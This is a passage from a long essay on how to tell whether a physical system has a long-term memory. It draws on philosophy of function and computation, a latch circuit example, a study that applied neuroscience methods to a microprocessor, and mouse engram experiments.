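The analysis of the noise does badly on every criterion, since it explains a sound by other sounds that merely occur together. The analysis of the water cycle does a little better, because evaporation and condensation differ in type from keeping a river full and must happen in a certain order, but the organisation is still very simple. Cummins therefore has grounds for calling the function of clouds uninteresting, but not for denying that they have one. He accepted that the difference is one of degree and admitted that this might be "philosophically disappointing".

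For memory, a difference of degree seems about right. A boulder stays where somebody put it in a hollow because of gravity and the shape of the ground. Its low score means only that dividing it into parts with functions adds little to that explanation. Analysing the latch explains more, because neither gate can do alone what the pair does. Cummins was impressed that a machine's capacity to store ones and zeros could, with enough organisation, become a capacity to solve logic problems.

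### Selection and mechanism

Selected-effect theories distinguish hearts from clouds. In 1973 Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Millikan and Karen Neander later tied this to natural selection: hearts have the function of pumping because earlier hearts helped animals reproduce by pumping. Clouds were not selected for their effects in this way, and presumably heart sounds weren't either.

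These theories also make sense of malfunction. A stopped heart can no longer pump, so by Cummins's definition pumping is no longer its function, whereas a doctor would say that it is failing at its function. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that physiologists need a notion of normal function to explain how bodies and brains work, even though the fact that a trait was selected has no causal effect on what it does now. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* agrees with Cummins that the aim is to explain present capacities, but suggests that a historical condition might solve some problems with such explanations.

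Cummins thought Wright's "because" needed explaining as much as "function" did. He also doubted that selection explains why an organism has a part. Freshwater protozoans have a contractile vacuole, which pumps out excess water. Some marine protozoans have one too, although they tend to lose water, and its presence probably has the same explanation in both. He argued that selection eliminates organisms with bad genetic plans but doesn't produce the plans. A defender of selected effects could reply that selection needs to explain only why a plan became common. Cummins's pigeon example is harder to answer: if flying became a waste of energy for pigeons, anatomists would still explain how pigeons fly by what their wings do.

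Mechanistic accounts describe how a part fits into a working whole. Carl Craver tests whether changing the part changes what the whole does, and whether setting the whole to work changes the part. For computing systems, Gualtiero Piccinini adds that computing must be the mechanism's function, meaning roughly that it regularly contributes to an organism's goals, such as survival. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) doubts that such functions are what distinguish computers from other systems.

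We can use only some of these accounts if we don't know where a system came from. Cummins imagines a stone fragment that fell from a ruined building onto a mosaic of the zodiac. It looks like the remains of a sundial, and local people have told the time by its shadow for centuries, but nobody put it there for that purpose. A visitor who followed the shadow for a day could work out how the stone tells the time without knowing its history. We can apply Cummins's analysis and Craver's test to other objects of unknown history in the same way. Piccinini's condition requires some knowledge of how the organism lives, but not of its ancestors. To apply a selected-effect theory, we'd have to reconstruct the history, perhaps by comparing related species.

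If having a memory required the right history, we could confirm all eight entries in the one-bit table, take the mechanism apart, and still not know whether the object had a memory. It is more practical to use present causes to find out what a part does, and to use history to judge whether a part that does something else has gone wrong.

### Boundaries, timescales and parts

The choice of boundary also matters for systems other than the bucket of sand and its reader. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, describe someone who observes a computer's working memory but not its disk. What the working memory does next depends on its past as well as its present state, because earlier events left data on the disk. If we include the disk, the computer's present state contains everything from the past that still affects what it does next. Similarly, someone who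 sees only the latch's inputs and output needs to know what happened earlier to predict the output, unless they also see $Q$.

Whether a slime mould's trail counts as memory also depends on where the investigator draws the system's boundary. If the slime on the ground is an input, the organism is only responding to a present stimulus, but if the slime is part of the system, the system has stored where the organism went. Once she has drawn the boundary, she can test whether the response depends on earlier inputs. She also chooses how long to wait before the test, but whether anything is left by then depends on the object. For example, a capacitor that returns its bit after a thousandth of a second may have lost it after an hour.

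Anatomy is a reasonable first guess about a system's parts, but explaining a capacity may require dividing the system differently. Cummins notes that glial cells, which surround and support neurons, are certainly part of the brain. Whether they are part of the nervous *system* depends on whether we need them to explain capacities such as coordinated movement. The store a biologist is looking for may therefore include only some of the cells in a region, or cells in several regions.

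### Neuroscience on a games console

Neuroscientists cannot check their conclusions about a brain against a known right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. This chip ran the Apple I, and a close relative of it ran games on the Atari console. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate every transistor and wire. They used three games as the chip's "behaviours", *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. The simulation started each game and ran it for ten seconds without a player.

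First they damaged the chip one transistor at a time, by forcing each transistor to stay on. They counted a game as lost if the chip never drew the game's first picture.

| Games lost | Transistors |
|---|---|
| none | 1,565 |
| one | 186 |
| two | 200 |
| all three | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly off.) Each of the 186 transistors that stopped only one game did so because that game needed a certain operation in order to start and the others didn't. It would be careless to call one of them a *Donkey Kong* transistor, because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two bits, that have nothing to do with any particular game.

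The same mistake is possible with the latch. Suppose we damage the gate that produces $Q'$, so that its output is always 0. The equation for the other gate then reduces to $Q = \neg R$. During write-0, $R$ is 1 and $Q$ goes to 0 as it should, but as soon as the write ends, $R$ returns to 0 and $Q$ returns to 1. The device can still keep a 1 but not a 0. If we instead damage the gate that produces $Q$ in the same way, the device can keep a 0 but not a 1. Neither gate stores anything, since the bit depends on the loop between them, but an investigator could conclude from these results that one gate stores zeros and the other stores ones.

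The 1,565 transistors whose loss had no effect may still do something. The games may not have used them while starting up, or another part may have done their work. Cummins similarly points out that someone who loses the left kidney can usually manage with the right, even though the left one had been cleaning the blood.

Jonas and Kording also recorded from the undamaged chip. They treated each switch from off to on as a neuron firing, and found a few transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A neuroscientist might call a neuron that behaved this way "tuned" to brightness. But none of the five transistors they show is directly related to the pixel's brightness, and they suspect that the pattern reflects different stages of the game. When they averaged activity over small areas, as brain scans do, they found rhythms much like those in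 real brains, but these were by-products of the computation and showed little about how information moved through the chip.

They then used Granger causality, a statistical method that tests whether the past of one signal improves predictions of another beyond what the second signal's own past allows. It correctly indicated that the registers, which are small stores inside the processor, influence the accumulator, where results of arithmetic collect. But in *Pitfall* it missed the known influence in the other direction. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns. Two of these followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. An investigator who found this last signal in a brain might well take it for a sign of memory, and she'd be right that the two were related, but she still wouldn't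 know what was stored or where.

An analysis of the wiring was perhaps the most successful method for finding memory. It grouped the transistors around three registers by their connections, and one group contained the transistors that hold their state from one step to the next. But engineers can recognise what that group does because they already know the chip. Jonas and Kording say the analysis brought them nowhere near understanding how the processor works.

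As with the artificial networks, complete data and perfect control over every part were not enough. Much of the difficulty came from the choice of capacity. Starting a game uses many of the processor's operations at once, so a failure to start reveals little about which of them a transistor contributes to. *Computation in Context* observes that scientific explanations often answer a question about a contrast, such as why a robot took one path and not another. Two programs that differed only in whether they added a number would have provided a useful contrast. Jonas and Kording suggest something similar, a program that performs the same mathematical operation at every step. They also say that knowing processors contain adders would have helped, because they could then have looked for one.

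They caution that brains differ from processors. Neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types, and typically have thousands of times as many inputs as a transistor. So their results don't show that particular findings about brains are wrong, but that these methods can produce orderly, repeatable results without identifying what a system's parts do.

In the last step of the procedure, a proposed analysis has to yield the capacity using only its description of the parts. The simulation shows why this restriction is needed. It copies every transistor and wire and starts the games perfectly, so it "yields the capacity", but it doesn't show what any part contributes. Jonas and Kording mention a stricter standard: we understand a part when we can describe its inputs, its outputs and how it turns one into the other so accurately that an artificial component could replace it. If we replace the latch's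 gates with any other devices that follow the NOR rule, and the circuit still holds a bit, the NOR rule and the loop were enough to explain the memory.

### AND or OR

Even a part that we can replace perfectly may have more than one description. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe a gate with two inputs and one output, where a voltage between 0.2 and 0.7 volts counts as "low" and one between 1.0 and 1.5 volts counts as "high".

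| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | low |
| low | high | low |
| high | low | low |
| high | high | high |

If high means "true" and low means "false", the output is true only when both inputs are true, so the gate computes AND. If we swap the labels, the output is true when at least one input is true, and the gate computes OR. We can't decide between the two descriptions by experimenting on the gate, because they imply the same voltages in every case.

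This problem is more limited than the one with Putnam's rock because, on Fresco and colleagues' account, we can choose only the labels for groups of physical states, not the groups themselves. A claim that the gate responds the same way to certain voltages is a scientific hypothesis that measurements can refute.

Joe Dewhurst proposed to avoid the problem by identifying a computation with its physical inputs and outputs. Fresco and colleagues object that two AND gates that work at different voltages would then compute different functions, as would an electrical gate and one that runs on water pressure. Worse, some AND gates and OR gates would compute the same function.

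Shagrir holds that what a system's states represent is part of what makes it a computer. *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* discusses his example of a system that receives signals from two sensors and controls an arm. We'd call the system an OR gate in a setting where the arm moves if either sensor is active, and an AND gate in one where it moves only if both are. The reply treats representation as a gloss that we put on a system. Shagrir answers that the description of the computation must then be partly a gloss as well.

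Others look at what surrounds the gate. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, appeal where necessary to the functions of the wider system, including distant effects. Fresco and Miłkowski, in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*, defend a mechanistic solution. In their joint article, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf don't regard the indeterminacy as a defect, and speculate that a brain might use the same structure for several tasks, each relying on a different computation that the structure performs. But they advise a scientist who thinks that some neurons compute AND to examine the neighbouring structures before concluding that AND explains the animal's behaviour.

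### Relabelling a memory

The one-bit memory doesn't have this problem, because swapping 0 and 1 throughout only exchanges the two rows of its table. Logicians call a function *self-dual* if this swap leaves it unchanged. Negation and the rule "return what somebody wrote" are self-dual, but AND isn't.

The parts of the latch do change. If we swap the labels on all its wires, each NOR gate becomes a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. The equations become

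$$Q = \neg(R \land Q'), \qquad Q' = \neg(S \land Q).$$

The circuit now keeps its state when both input wires are at 1 instead of 0, but each gate's output still holds the other's in place. Whether the parts are NOR gates or NAND gates therefore depends on our labels, but the whole is a one-bit memory under either labeling. An investigator can be sure that she has found a memory before she has settled the logical description of any of its parts.

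What a system remembers is less certain than whether it remembers anything, because it can depend on how we label the system's states and inputs. Consider a device that starts at 0 and changes permanently to 1 the first time its input is 1. Its state is 1 if *any* input so far has been 1. If we swap the labels 0 and 1 for both states and inputs, the same device starts at 1 and changes permanently to 0 the first time its input is 0, so its state is 1 only if *every* input so far has been 1. Under both descriptions the device carries a trace of its past, but they differ on whether it records that something has happened at least once or that it has happened every time.

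We could also swap the labels on the writes and leave the outputs alone. The latch would then return the opposite of what somebody wrote. Its table would change, but what happened earlier would still affect what it does later, and no one-to-one relabelling can remove that dependence.

The read-out can settle how to group a store's states when the store alone leaves this open. Suppose a store can stay at a low, medium or high level. It is a one-bit memory whether we group medium with high or with low, but after somebody sets it to medium, it holds a 1 under the first grouping and a 0 under the second. If a lamp connected to the store lights only at the high level, then medium and low have the same effect on the lamp, which is a reason to group them together.

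A biologist's claim that a mouse has a memory doesn't depend on which internal state she calls 1. To say that the mouse remembers a shock in this cage, she needs more evidence, such as what produced the stored state and which responses it affects.

### No decoding rule in advance

Wolpert and Korbel call a mapping from physical states to symbols a *decoding map*, and the engineer of an ordinary computer chooses this map beforehand. Wolpert and Korbel study what they call non-constructed computers, such as brains, cells and insect colonies, for which an investigator has to infer the map or impose one. This problem arises only when we don't know the map beforehand, regardless of who made the machine. For example, it would not arise for an alien computer found with its instruction manual.

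They define what it takes for a physical system to *emulate* an abstract machine. Let $f$ describe how the physical states change between the times $t$ and $t'$, and let $g$ do the same for the abstract states. An encoding $\varphi$ assigns to each abstract state $y$ a set of physical states, and these sets don't overlap. The system emulates the machine if

$$f(t, t', \varphi(y)) \subseteq \varphi(g(t, t', y))$$

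for every abstract state and every pair of times. The physical changes must mirror the abstract ones, as on the simple mapping account, but they must do so from every physical state that stands for $y$, including those the system never happens to enter. A latch with both inputs low does this for a bit that stays unchanged, since every state with $Q$ high and $Q'$ low leads to another such state.

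Wolpert and Korbel then ask for the set of all machines that a given system emulates. The set is usually large and often infinite. For example, a system that emulates a universal computer can run any program we put in its initial state. If we consider only the initial states that contain one particular program, the system also emulates a machine that runs only that program. Wolpert and Korbel see no obvious way to single out one machine as the one the system implements. They concede that the question is ill-posed, but think we need an answer before we can have a general theory of what natural systems compute.

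Wolpert and Korbel discuss some possible restrictions. We can limit how much computing the encoding and decoding may do, as Aaronson proposed for his waterfall, although too strict a limit would exclude translations we might want to allow. Or we can assume that the system is good at some task and ask how it performs it, as some neuroscientists have done by assuming that the brain records memories optimally. Wolpert and Korbel point out that for most natural systems we don't know of any such task.

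Their definition also puts all the input into the starting state. The system receives no input after that, so Chalmers's clock and dial would satisfy the definition. They recognise that brains constantly receive new input and list systems that interact with their surroundings among the open problems.

Later inputs are essential to memory, and they also give an investigator a place to start. She can choose two treatments for a mouse, a shock in a certain cage and a visit to the same cage without a shock, before she has any map for decoding its internal states. These treatments are the two writes, the days afterwards are the wait, and returning the mouse to the cage is the read, with freezing as the output. She can then look inside the mouse for a difference that the treatments produce and that lasts through the wait, and test whether changing it changes the freezing. If it does, she has a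 candidate for the stored state, which she has decoded by what produces it and what it does.

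## What counts as long-term memory

Whether the mouse's stored state counts as a memory depends on what memory requires, and physicists, neuroscientists and philosophers disagree about that. Some of their definitions include the bucket of sand, and others might exclude the mouse.

### From bubbles to conscious recollection

Keim and colleagues give one of the broadest definitions: a system has a memory if traces of its past can be written into its state, retrieved later and erased. The definition doesn't mention organisms or behaviour. Erasing seems to be optional, since they count punched cards as memory, and a hole in a card is hard to undo. Retrieval is required, as one of their examples shows. When an air bubble breaks away from an underwater nozzle, the shape of the nozzle makes the thinning neck of air vibrate in several ways at once. The relative strengths of these vibrations stay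 measurable until the neck breaks. Their timing also survives, but it soon can no longer be retrieved, because the frequency rises so steeply that the measurement error exceeds half a cycle. Keim and colleagues conclude that the bubble effectively remembers only half of its initial conditions.

Biologists usually define memory by a change in behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017), memory in the broadest sense is whatever results from learning in humans and other agents, so any change in an agent's behavioural tendencies due to its experience potentially counts. Josselyn and Tonegawa (2020), in *Memory engrams*, define memory as the ability to use the past in the service of the present or future. On either definition, a trace that could never affect what the organism does is not a memory. Lissek (2025) instead defines memory by the trace. He thinks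 it plausible that memory is a basic characteristic of all cells, and describes stores made of long-lived chemical changes to DNA, RNA and proteins. This definition includes any "memory-relevant" molecular change, so an investigator has to find out by other means which changes are relevant.

Neuroscientists call the lasting physical change behind a memory an *engram*, or memory trace, a term the German biologist Richard Semon introduced in 1904. *The memory engram* quotes his observation that a temporary stimulus can leave an organism permanently affected. Semon called this permanent change in the "organic substance" the engram, and he called the process by which a cue reawakens it *ecphory*. Neuroscientists have since drawn four conditions from his account: an engram persists; a suitable cue can make it affect behaviour; its content reflects what happened and predicts what the organism can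 recall; and it can lie dormant between the event and the recall.

Semon's own notion was wider than this. *The Emergent Engram* points out that he regarded heredity and memory as the same phenomenon. Few neuroscientists would now call an inherited trait a memory, presumably because the events that produced it didn't happen to the organism that has it.

Philosophers often ask what it takes for a person to remember a particular event. On the causal theory, which C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher proposed in 1966, the person's experience of the event must have left a trace in them, and that trace must help to produce what they now bring to mind. Suppose a woman knows that she visited the CN Tower as a child only because her parents later told her. The visit is one of the causes of her knowledge, but it caused it through her parents' memories rather than through a trace in her, so on this theory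 she doesn't remember the visit. Martin and Deutscher also imagined a painter who paints a scene he believes is imaginary, although it exactly matches one he saw as a child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as intuitive that he is remembering the scene, even though he doesn't believe he is.

The psychologist Stanley Klein reserves the word "memory" for conscious recollection, with a sense of travelling back in time to re-experience the event. By this standard the painter doesn't remember the scene, and nobody could show that a mouse remembers anything, because we have no access to its experience. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian replies that some patients appear to recall events from their own past even though their sense of re-experiencing them is impaired. Klein's definition would also settle in advance whether memory requires consciousness, which is better treated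 as a separate question.

In *What Counts as a Memory?*, Colaço (2022) defends broad definitions of memory, ones that cover worms and sea snails as well as people. He argues that a definition can serve as a hypothesis, a basis for inferences that scientists test while they are still working out which phenomena belong together. If a sea snail's memory and a mouse's are of one kind, for example, discoveries about how the snail's memory lasts should help predict something about the mouse's. If such predictions keep failing, the category is too broad. Colaço thinks critics overlook this use of definitions when they object that a broad definition lets in things that aren't memory, or shows that memory isn't a *natural kind* (a grouping that reflects a real division in nature). Michaelian has argued that memory isn't a natural kind, because remembering facts and events involves stored content and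 other kinds of memory don't.

### A working list

We can treat the following list as a hypothesis in this sense. It collects conditions from the definitions above, though most of those definitions include only some of the conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Selective writing | Some events change the state and others leave it alone | Keim and colleagues; Josselyn and Tonegawa |
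| Persistence | The change outlasts the event | Semon; Josselyn and Tonegawa |
| Dormancy | The state can stay in place without affecting behaviour | Semon; Josselyn and Tonegawa |
| Dependence on the event | Different events leave different states | Semon; Keim and colleagues |
| Read-out | A later input makes the state affect what happens | Semon; Keim and colleagues |
| Effect through the state | The event affects the later response by way of the state | Martin and Deutscher; Josselyn and Tonegawa |

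The dormancy condition is easy to dispute. Someone can keep a telephone number in mind by repeating it, and psychologists call this working memory, although nothing about it is dormant. The condition suits long-term memory better, but even there it has to be applied carefully. The latch's two gates constantly use power to keep each other in the same state. Only their effect on the output wire is dormant, since the wire carries nothing until the switch closes.

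Philosophers also disagree about how much of an event a memory has to preserve. Some hold that a person can genuinely remember an event even if nothing she brings to mind was part of the original experience, though they grant that remembering draws on information from experience. Others deny that genuine memory can add anything. The condition in the table requires only that the state would have been different if something else had happened, which is weaker than either view about content.

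### Records and memories

A more serious disagreement is about who has to read the stored trace. *The neurobiological foundation of memory retrieval* (Frankland, Josselyn and Köhler, 2019) describes recall as an interaction between a cue and a stored trace. In a mouse, both the trace and the process that the cue sets off belong to the animal, whereas a tree has only the trace, which a forester has to read.

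A *record* is a lasting effect from which an observer can infer the past but which the system itself does not use. Cosmologists infer earlier conditions from the present state of the universe, but few people would say that the universe remembers them. The physicists' definition does not distinguish records from memories, but the distinction affects what we can predict. We can infer something about the past from either, and from a memory we can also infer something about what the system will do.

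A system can have a memory, and not just hold a record, even if an outside operator prompts it. When a second person turns the rod in Paulsen and Keim's bucket, the sand's resistance depends on the stored direction. In this limited sense the sand responds to its own past. We can therefore require that the system's own response depend on the stored state without requiring that the system supply the cue. People who want the response to serve some goal of the system, or to involve understanding, will exclude the sand.

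Whether something meets this requirement still depends on where we draw the system's boundary. A disk on a shelf is a store that no system is using, but it becomes part of a computer's memory when somebody installs it. A forester who consults old tree rings to decide what to plant uses them much as she would use a notebook. The forester and the tree together then have a memory of past droughts, but the tree alone does not.

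### Two conditions in symbols

Two of the ideas on the list can be made exact. Let $E$ be the past event, $S$ the state of the supposed store at some later time, $X$ the present input and $R$ the response. The first condition is that the state carries information about the event even if we already know the present input:

$$I(E; S \mid X) > 0.$$

The quantity $I$ is the average number of bits by which learning $S$ reduces our uncertainty about $E$ when we know $X$. The second condition is that setting the state by intervention changes the response:

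$$P(R \mid \mathrm{do}(S = s),\, X = x) \neq P(R \mid \mathrm{do}(S = s'),\, X = x)$$

for at least one input $x$ and one pair of states $s$ and $s'$. The symbol $\mathrm{do}$ marks the intervention.

Suppose we toss a fair coin to choose between write-0 and write-1, let the one-bit memory wait, and then read it. Before looking at the state, we have one bit of uncertainty about which write occurred. After looking, we have none, so $I = 1$. If we set the state to 1 just before the read, the probability of the output "1" is 1, and if we set it to 0, the probability is 0.

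An unreliable device shows that the two conditions test different things. If the stored bit is wrong by the time of the read in one run out of ten, then

$$I = 1 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1 + 0.9 \log_2 0.9 \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}.$$

The second condition holds as strongly as before, because setting the state just before the read avoids errors during the waiting period. If the store is perfect but the switch fails to close half the time, $I$ is again 1, but setting the state to 1 yields the output "1" with probability 0.5. $I$ measures how well the device keeps the bit, and the probability measures how well the device reads it.

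We need to hold the present input fixed because the present often resembles the past. Suppose that hot and cool days are equally common and that each day is like the one before 80 per cent of the time. Today's thermometer reading then carries about 0.28 bits of information on whether yesterday was hot. But the thermometer responds only to today's temperature, so once we know that temperature, the reading adds no information about yesterday. Therefore $I(E; S \mid X) = 0$, and the thermometer does not meet the condition for long-term memory.

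Tree rings meet the first condition. To take invented numbers, suppose half of all years are dry, and a tree forms a narrow ring in 90 per cent of dry years but in only 20 per cent of wet ones. An old ring then carries about 0.4 bits of information about whether its year was dry, and knowing today's weather doesn't make that information redundant. The second condition has to be tested against a particular response, such as whether the tree closes its leaf pores on a dry afternoon. If it closes them on 70 per cent of such afternoons, and would do so just as often if we could exchange an old narrow ring for a wide one, the condition fails, so the rings are a record of drought but not a memory that guides the pores.

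This result applies only to the chosen response. Exchanging a ring might well change how the trunk bends in the wind, because the ring is also wood that helps to hold the tree up. The result also does not rule out that the tree stores information about past droughts elsewhere.

The same physical part must meet both conditions, and the investigator should choose that part beforehand. Otherwise she could choose a combination of the old ring and the signal that closes the pores, which would meet both conditions as a parasite feature does. She can also check whether the past event affects the output by another route, by holding the part in one state and varying the event. If we force the latch's $Q$ high after either write, every read gives "1", so the write has no other route to the output. If the write still affected the reads, there would have to be a second store.

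### How long is long-term?

In 1968 the psychologists Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin divided human memory by duration. Sensory information persists for less than a second, short-term memory lasts up to about thirty seconds, and long-term memory holds information indefinitely. Neuroscientists typically test long-term memory in rodents a day or more after training. Josselyn and Tonegawa describe studies that compare recall after one day with recall after 14 or 36 days. Neuroscientists also associate long-term memory with a mechanism, the strengthening of connections between neurons. A drug that stops cells from making new proteins causes amnesia if an animal receives it before or immediately after an experience, apparently because this strengthening requires new proteins.

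Neither the durations nor the mechanism can define long-term memory in general, because a latch makes no proteins and thirty seconds has no special significance for it. We could instead compare how long the trace lasts with how long the system usually takes to respond to a change and settle. A latch that switches in a billionth of a second and keeps its bit for one second has kept it for a billion response times.

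A stone that is still warm an hour after sunset also carries a trace of the day, but it has kept this trace only for about as long as a stone takes to respond to any change in temperature. Many simple systems lose their past in this way. If $\tau$ is the system's response time, the fraction of an initial difference that remains after a time $t$ is

$$e^{-t/\tau}.$$

After five response times, 0.7 per cent of the difference remains, and after twenty, about two billionths. If half of the difference remains after a hundred response times, something other than this kind of settling must be maintaining it. In the latch, the loop between the gates does this. Keim and colleagues give an example of each kind from materials. Small particles suspended in a liquid gradually lose the trace of the last direction of shear because they drift about. Dry grains keep theirs until they are disturbed, because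 random thermal motion is far too weak to move a grain.

A trace still doesn't become long-term at any particular duration or number of response times. Suppose a one-bit memory has a 1 per cent chance of flipping by accident during each wait. After 10 waits, the stored bit is wrong about 9 per cent of the time and carries 0.56 bits of information about what was written. After 100 waits, it is wrong about 43 per cent of the time and carries 0.013 bits. The information keeps falling smoothly but never reaches zero. The point at which we stop calling this a memory depends on how reliable a response we need.

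A system may have more than one response time. A mouse can freeze within seconds of a sound, but its appetite changes over hours, so a trace that lasts an hour is long compared with the first response but not the second. If an investigator reports how long a trace lasted, how strong it was by then, and which response time she compared it with, readers can apply their own threshold.

### Four tests for a trace

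Most neuroscientists think that memories depend on changes in the strength of *synapses*, the connections between neurons. *Synaptic plasticity and memory* (2000), a review by Martin, Grimwood and Morris, states a strong form of this hypothesis: when a memory forms, activity changes the appropriate synapses, and these changes are necessary and sufficient for storing the information. The review also proposes tests of the hypothesis, each of which has a counterpart in the latch. *Elements of a neurobiological theory of the hippocampus* (2003), by Morris, Moser and colleagues, likewise begins from four criteria.

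| Test | In an animal | In the latch |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | If the animal remembers something, some synapses have changed | After write-1, $Q$ is high |
| Alteration before learning | Preventing the change during learning impairs the memory | With the $S$ wire cut, write-1 no longer changes a 0 to a 1 |
| Alteration after learning | Altering the changed synapses alters the memory | After write-1, forcing $Q$ low makes a read give "0" |
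| Mimicry | Producing the change artificially creates a memory of something that never happened | Forcing $Q$ high without a write makes a read give "1" |

Detectability corresponds to the first of the two formal conditions, and mimicry and alteration after learning correspond to the second. Alteration before learning tests the process that writes the memory. A system could pass this test for the wrong reason, since a drug that blocks synaptic change might also make an animal too ill to notice the shock.

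Josselyn and Tonegawa adapt these tests to groups of neurons. They ask whether the neurons active during an experience are active again during recall, whether disabling those neurons afterwards impairs recall, whether activating them produces recall without the usual cue, and whether researchers can create the trace of an experience that never happened.

### Disabling and reactivating a memory

The psychologist Karl Lashley spent more than thirty years trying to find where rats store what they have learned. He trained them to run a maze, removed pieces of the cortex, and tested them again. The more cortex he removed, the worse they performed, but it didn't matter which part he removed. Josselyn and Tonegawa suggest that the rats could solve the maze in several ways, and so didn't need any one region, or that he was looking in the wrong region.

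Modern experiments can select individual neurons by their activity. A neuron that has recently been active switches on certain genes, and researchers can attach another gene to these that labels the neuron permanently. In many mice engineered this way, doxycycline, a drug given in their food, prevents the labelling, so only neurons active while the drug is withheld are labelled. In an early study, Mark Mayford and colleagues labelled neurons while mice learned that a shock followed a tone. Three days later they put the mice back in the same place and checked which neurons were active. In one part of the amygdala, a region involved in fear, the two groups of neurons overlapped by about 11 per cent, more than expected by chance.

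An overlap doesn't show that the neurons contribute to the memory. To test this, Josselyn and colleagues increased the amount of a certain protein in a small random group of neurons in the amygdala of mice. The protein makes neurons more excitable and so more likely to become part of a new trace. They trained the mice to fear a tone and then killed only those neurons. The mice no longer froze normally when they heard the tone. Killing a similar number of other neurons didn't have this effect, and the treated mice could still learn a new fear, so general damage to the region doesn't explain the loss.

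Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory did the reverse. The researchers used mice whose labelled neurons would also make a protein that lets blue light activate them, and placed an optical fibre above the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. The experiment had these steps:

1. For five days, with doxycycline in their food, the mice visited a harmless cage, A, and received light there. They hardly froze.
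2. The researchers withdrew the drug for two days and gave the mice shocks in a different cage, B, so that neurons active at the time acquired the light-sensitive protein.
3. With the drug back in their food, the mice returned to cage A, where they had never had a shock, and received light again.

The mice now froze when the light was on, and they froze more than mice whose labelled neurons lacked the light-sensitive protein. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* describes another control group, which visited cage B but received no shocks there. Light didn't make these mice freeze, even though a new cage alone seemed to produce as much activity in the dentate gyrus as a new cage with shocks. Whether activating a set of neurons in this region caused freezing therefore depended on what had happened to the mouse when those neurons were first active.

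A window of two days probably labels many neurons that have nothing to do with the shock. *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning* reports a repeat of the experiment in another part of the hippocampus, with neurons labelled only during the five minutes after the first shock began. The next day, light again made the mice freeze in a neutral cage. It didn't do this to mice without labelled neurons, or to mice whose neurons the researchers had labelled for five minutes in a cage without shocks. But the shocked mice had more labelled neurons than this last group, so the difference in freezing may partly reflect the size of the trace rather than its content. The control in Tonegawa's study separates the two better.

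The time of the test also matters. In *Dynamic and selective engrams emerge with memory consolidation*, researchers reactivated labelled neurons 5, 12 or 24 hours after training. Freezing increased at all three times, but the increase was statistically significant only at 12 and 24 hours. At 5 hours, even the control mice froze a good deal in the neutral cage. Fear in every setting can show that something bad happened to a mouse without showing that the mouse associates the shock with a particular place.

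Nearly all of this evidence concerns fear, and *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* notes that the field's main principles come almost exclusively from studies of unpleasant memories. Freezing is easy to measure, but it shows little about what else the mouse may remember about the cage.

### Rewriting and implanting a memory

Activating neurons with light makes a trace take effect without changing what the trace contains, much as closing the latch's switch doesn't change $Q$, so it is not quite the intervention in the second formal condition. Another experiment that Josselyn and Tonegawa describe comes closer to setting the stored state. Researchers trained rats to fear a stimulus, using light on the endings of certain neurons in the amygdala instead of a sound. They then applied a pattern of light that weakens synapses, and the rats' recall got worse. A pattern that strengthens synapses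 restored it, a second round of weakening removed it again, and a second round of strengthening brought it back.

This is much like forcing $Q$ low and high in turn, and it is good evidence that the response depends on the strength of those synapses. But the same synapses carry the cue into the amygdala, so the experiment can't distinguish a change in the store from a change in the read-out. In the latch, we can separate the two by cutting the wire to the switch, which leaves $Q$ unchanged. If memories consist of stronger connections, the two may not be separable, because a stronger synapse both keeps a trace of the past and gives the present cue its effect.

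Researchers have also given mice memories of events that didn't happen. In one experiment, they labelled the neurons that were active while mice explored a harmless cage, A, and later reactivated those neurons while the mice received shocks in cage B. Afterwards the mice froze in B and in A, where they had never been shocked, but not in a third cage. The false memory of A and the real memory of B were each about half as strong as a normal one.

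Another group trained mice without natural experience. They activated one *glomerulus*, a cluster of nerve endings in the smell system that responds to a particular odour, together with a pathway that signals something pleasant or unpleasant. The mice later approached or avoided the real odour, although they had never smelled it during training. *Fat sensory cues in early life program central response to food* reports a partly artificial version, in which researchers paired light on one glomerulus with real food, a sugar-coated pellet. The mice then preferred the side of a box that smelled of acetophenone, which normally activates that glomerulus, to a side with a different odour. Mice without the protein that makes the glomerulus respond to light had no preference.

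Josselyn and Tonegawa consider the fully artificial experiment to satisfy the mimicry test. Strictly, though, the test requires researchers to produce the stored change itself. This experiment imitated the signals that an experience would have sent and left the mouse's brain to form the trace. The equivalent in the latch is pulsing the $S$ wire, not forcing $Q$ high. The experiment shows convincingly that the right signals are enough to write a memory, but an investigator could get this result without knowing what the trace consists of or where it is.

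### A trace that only light can read

The distinction between a record and a memory is hard to apply to mice with what Josselyn and Tonegawa call *silent engrams*. Researchers gave mice shocks in a cage and injected them right afterwards with a drug that blocks protein synthesis. When the mice returned to the cage the next day, they hardly froze. But they did freeze when researchers shone light on the neurons that had been active during the shocks, even eight days after training. These neurons had weaker synapses than those of untreated mice, and fewer of the tiny spines on which synapses form. When researchers genetically increased the number of spines, the cage alone made the mice freeze.

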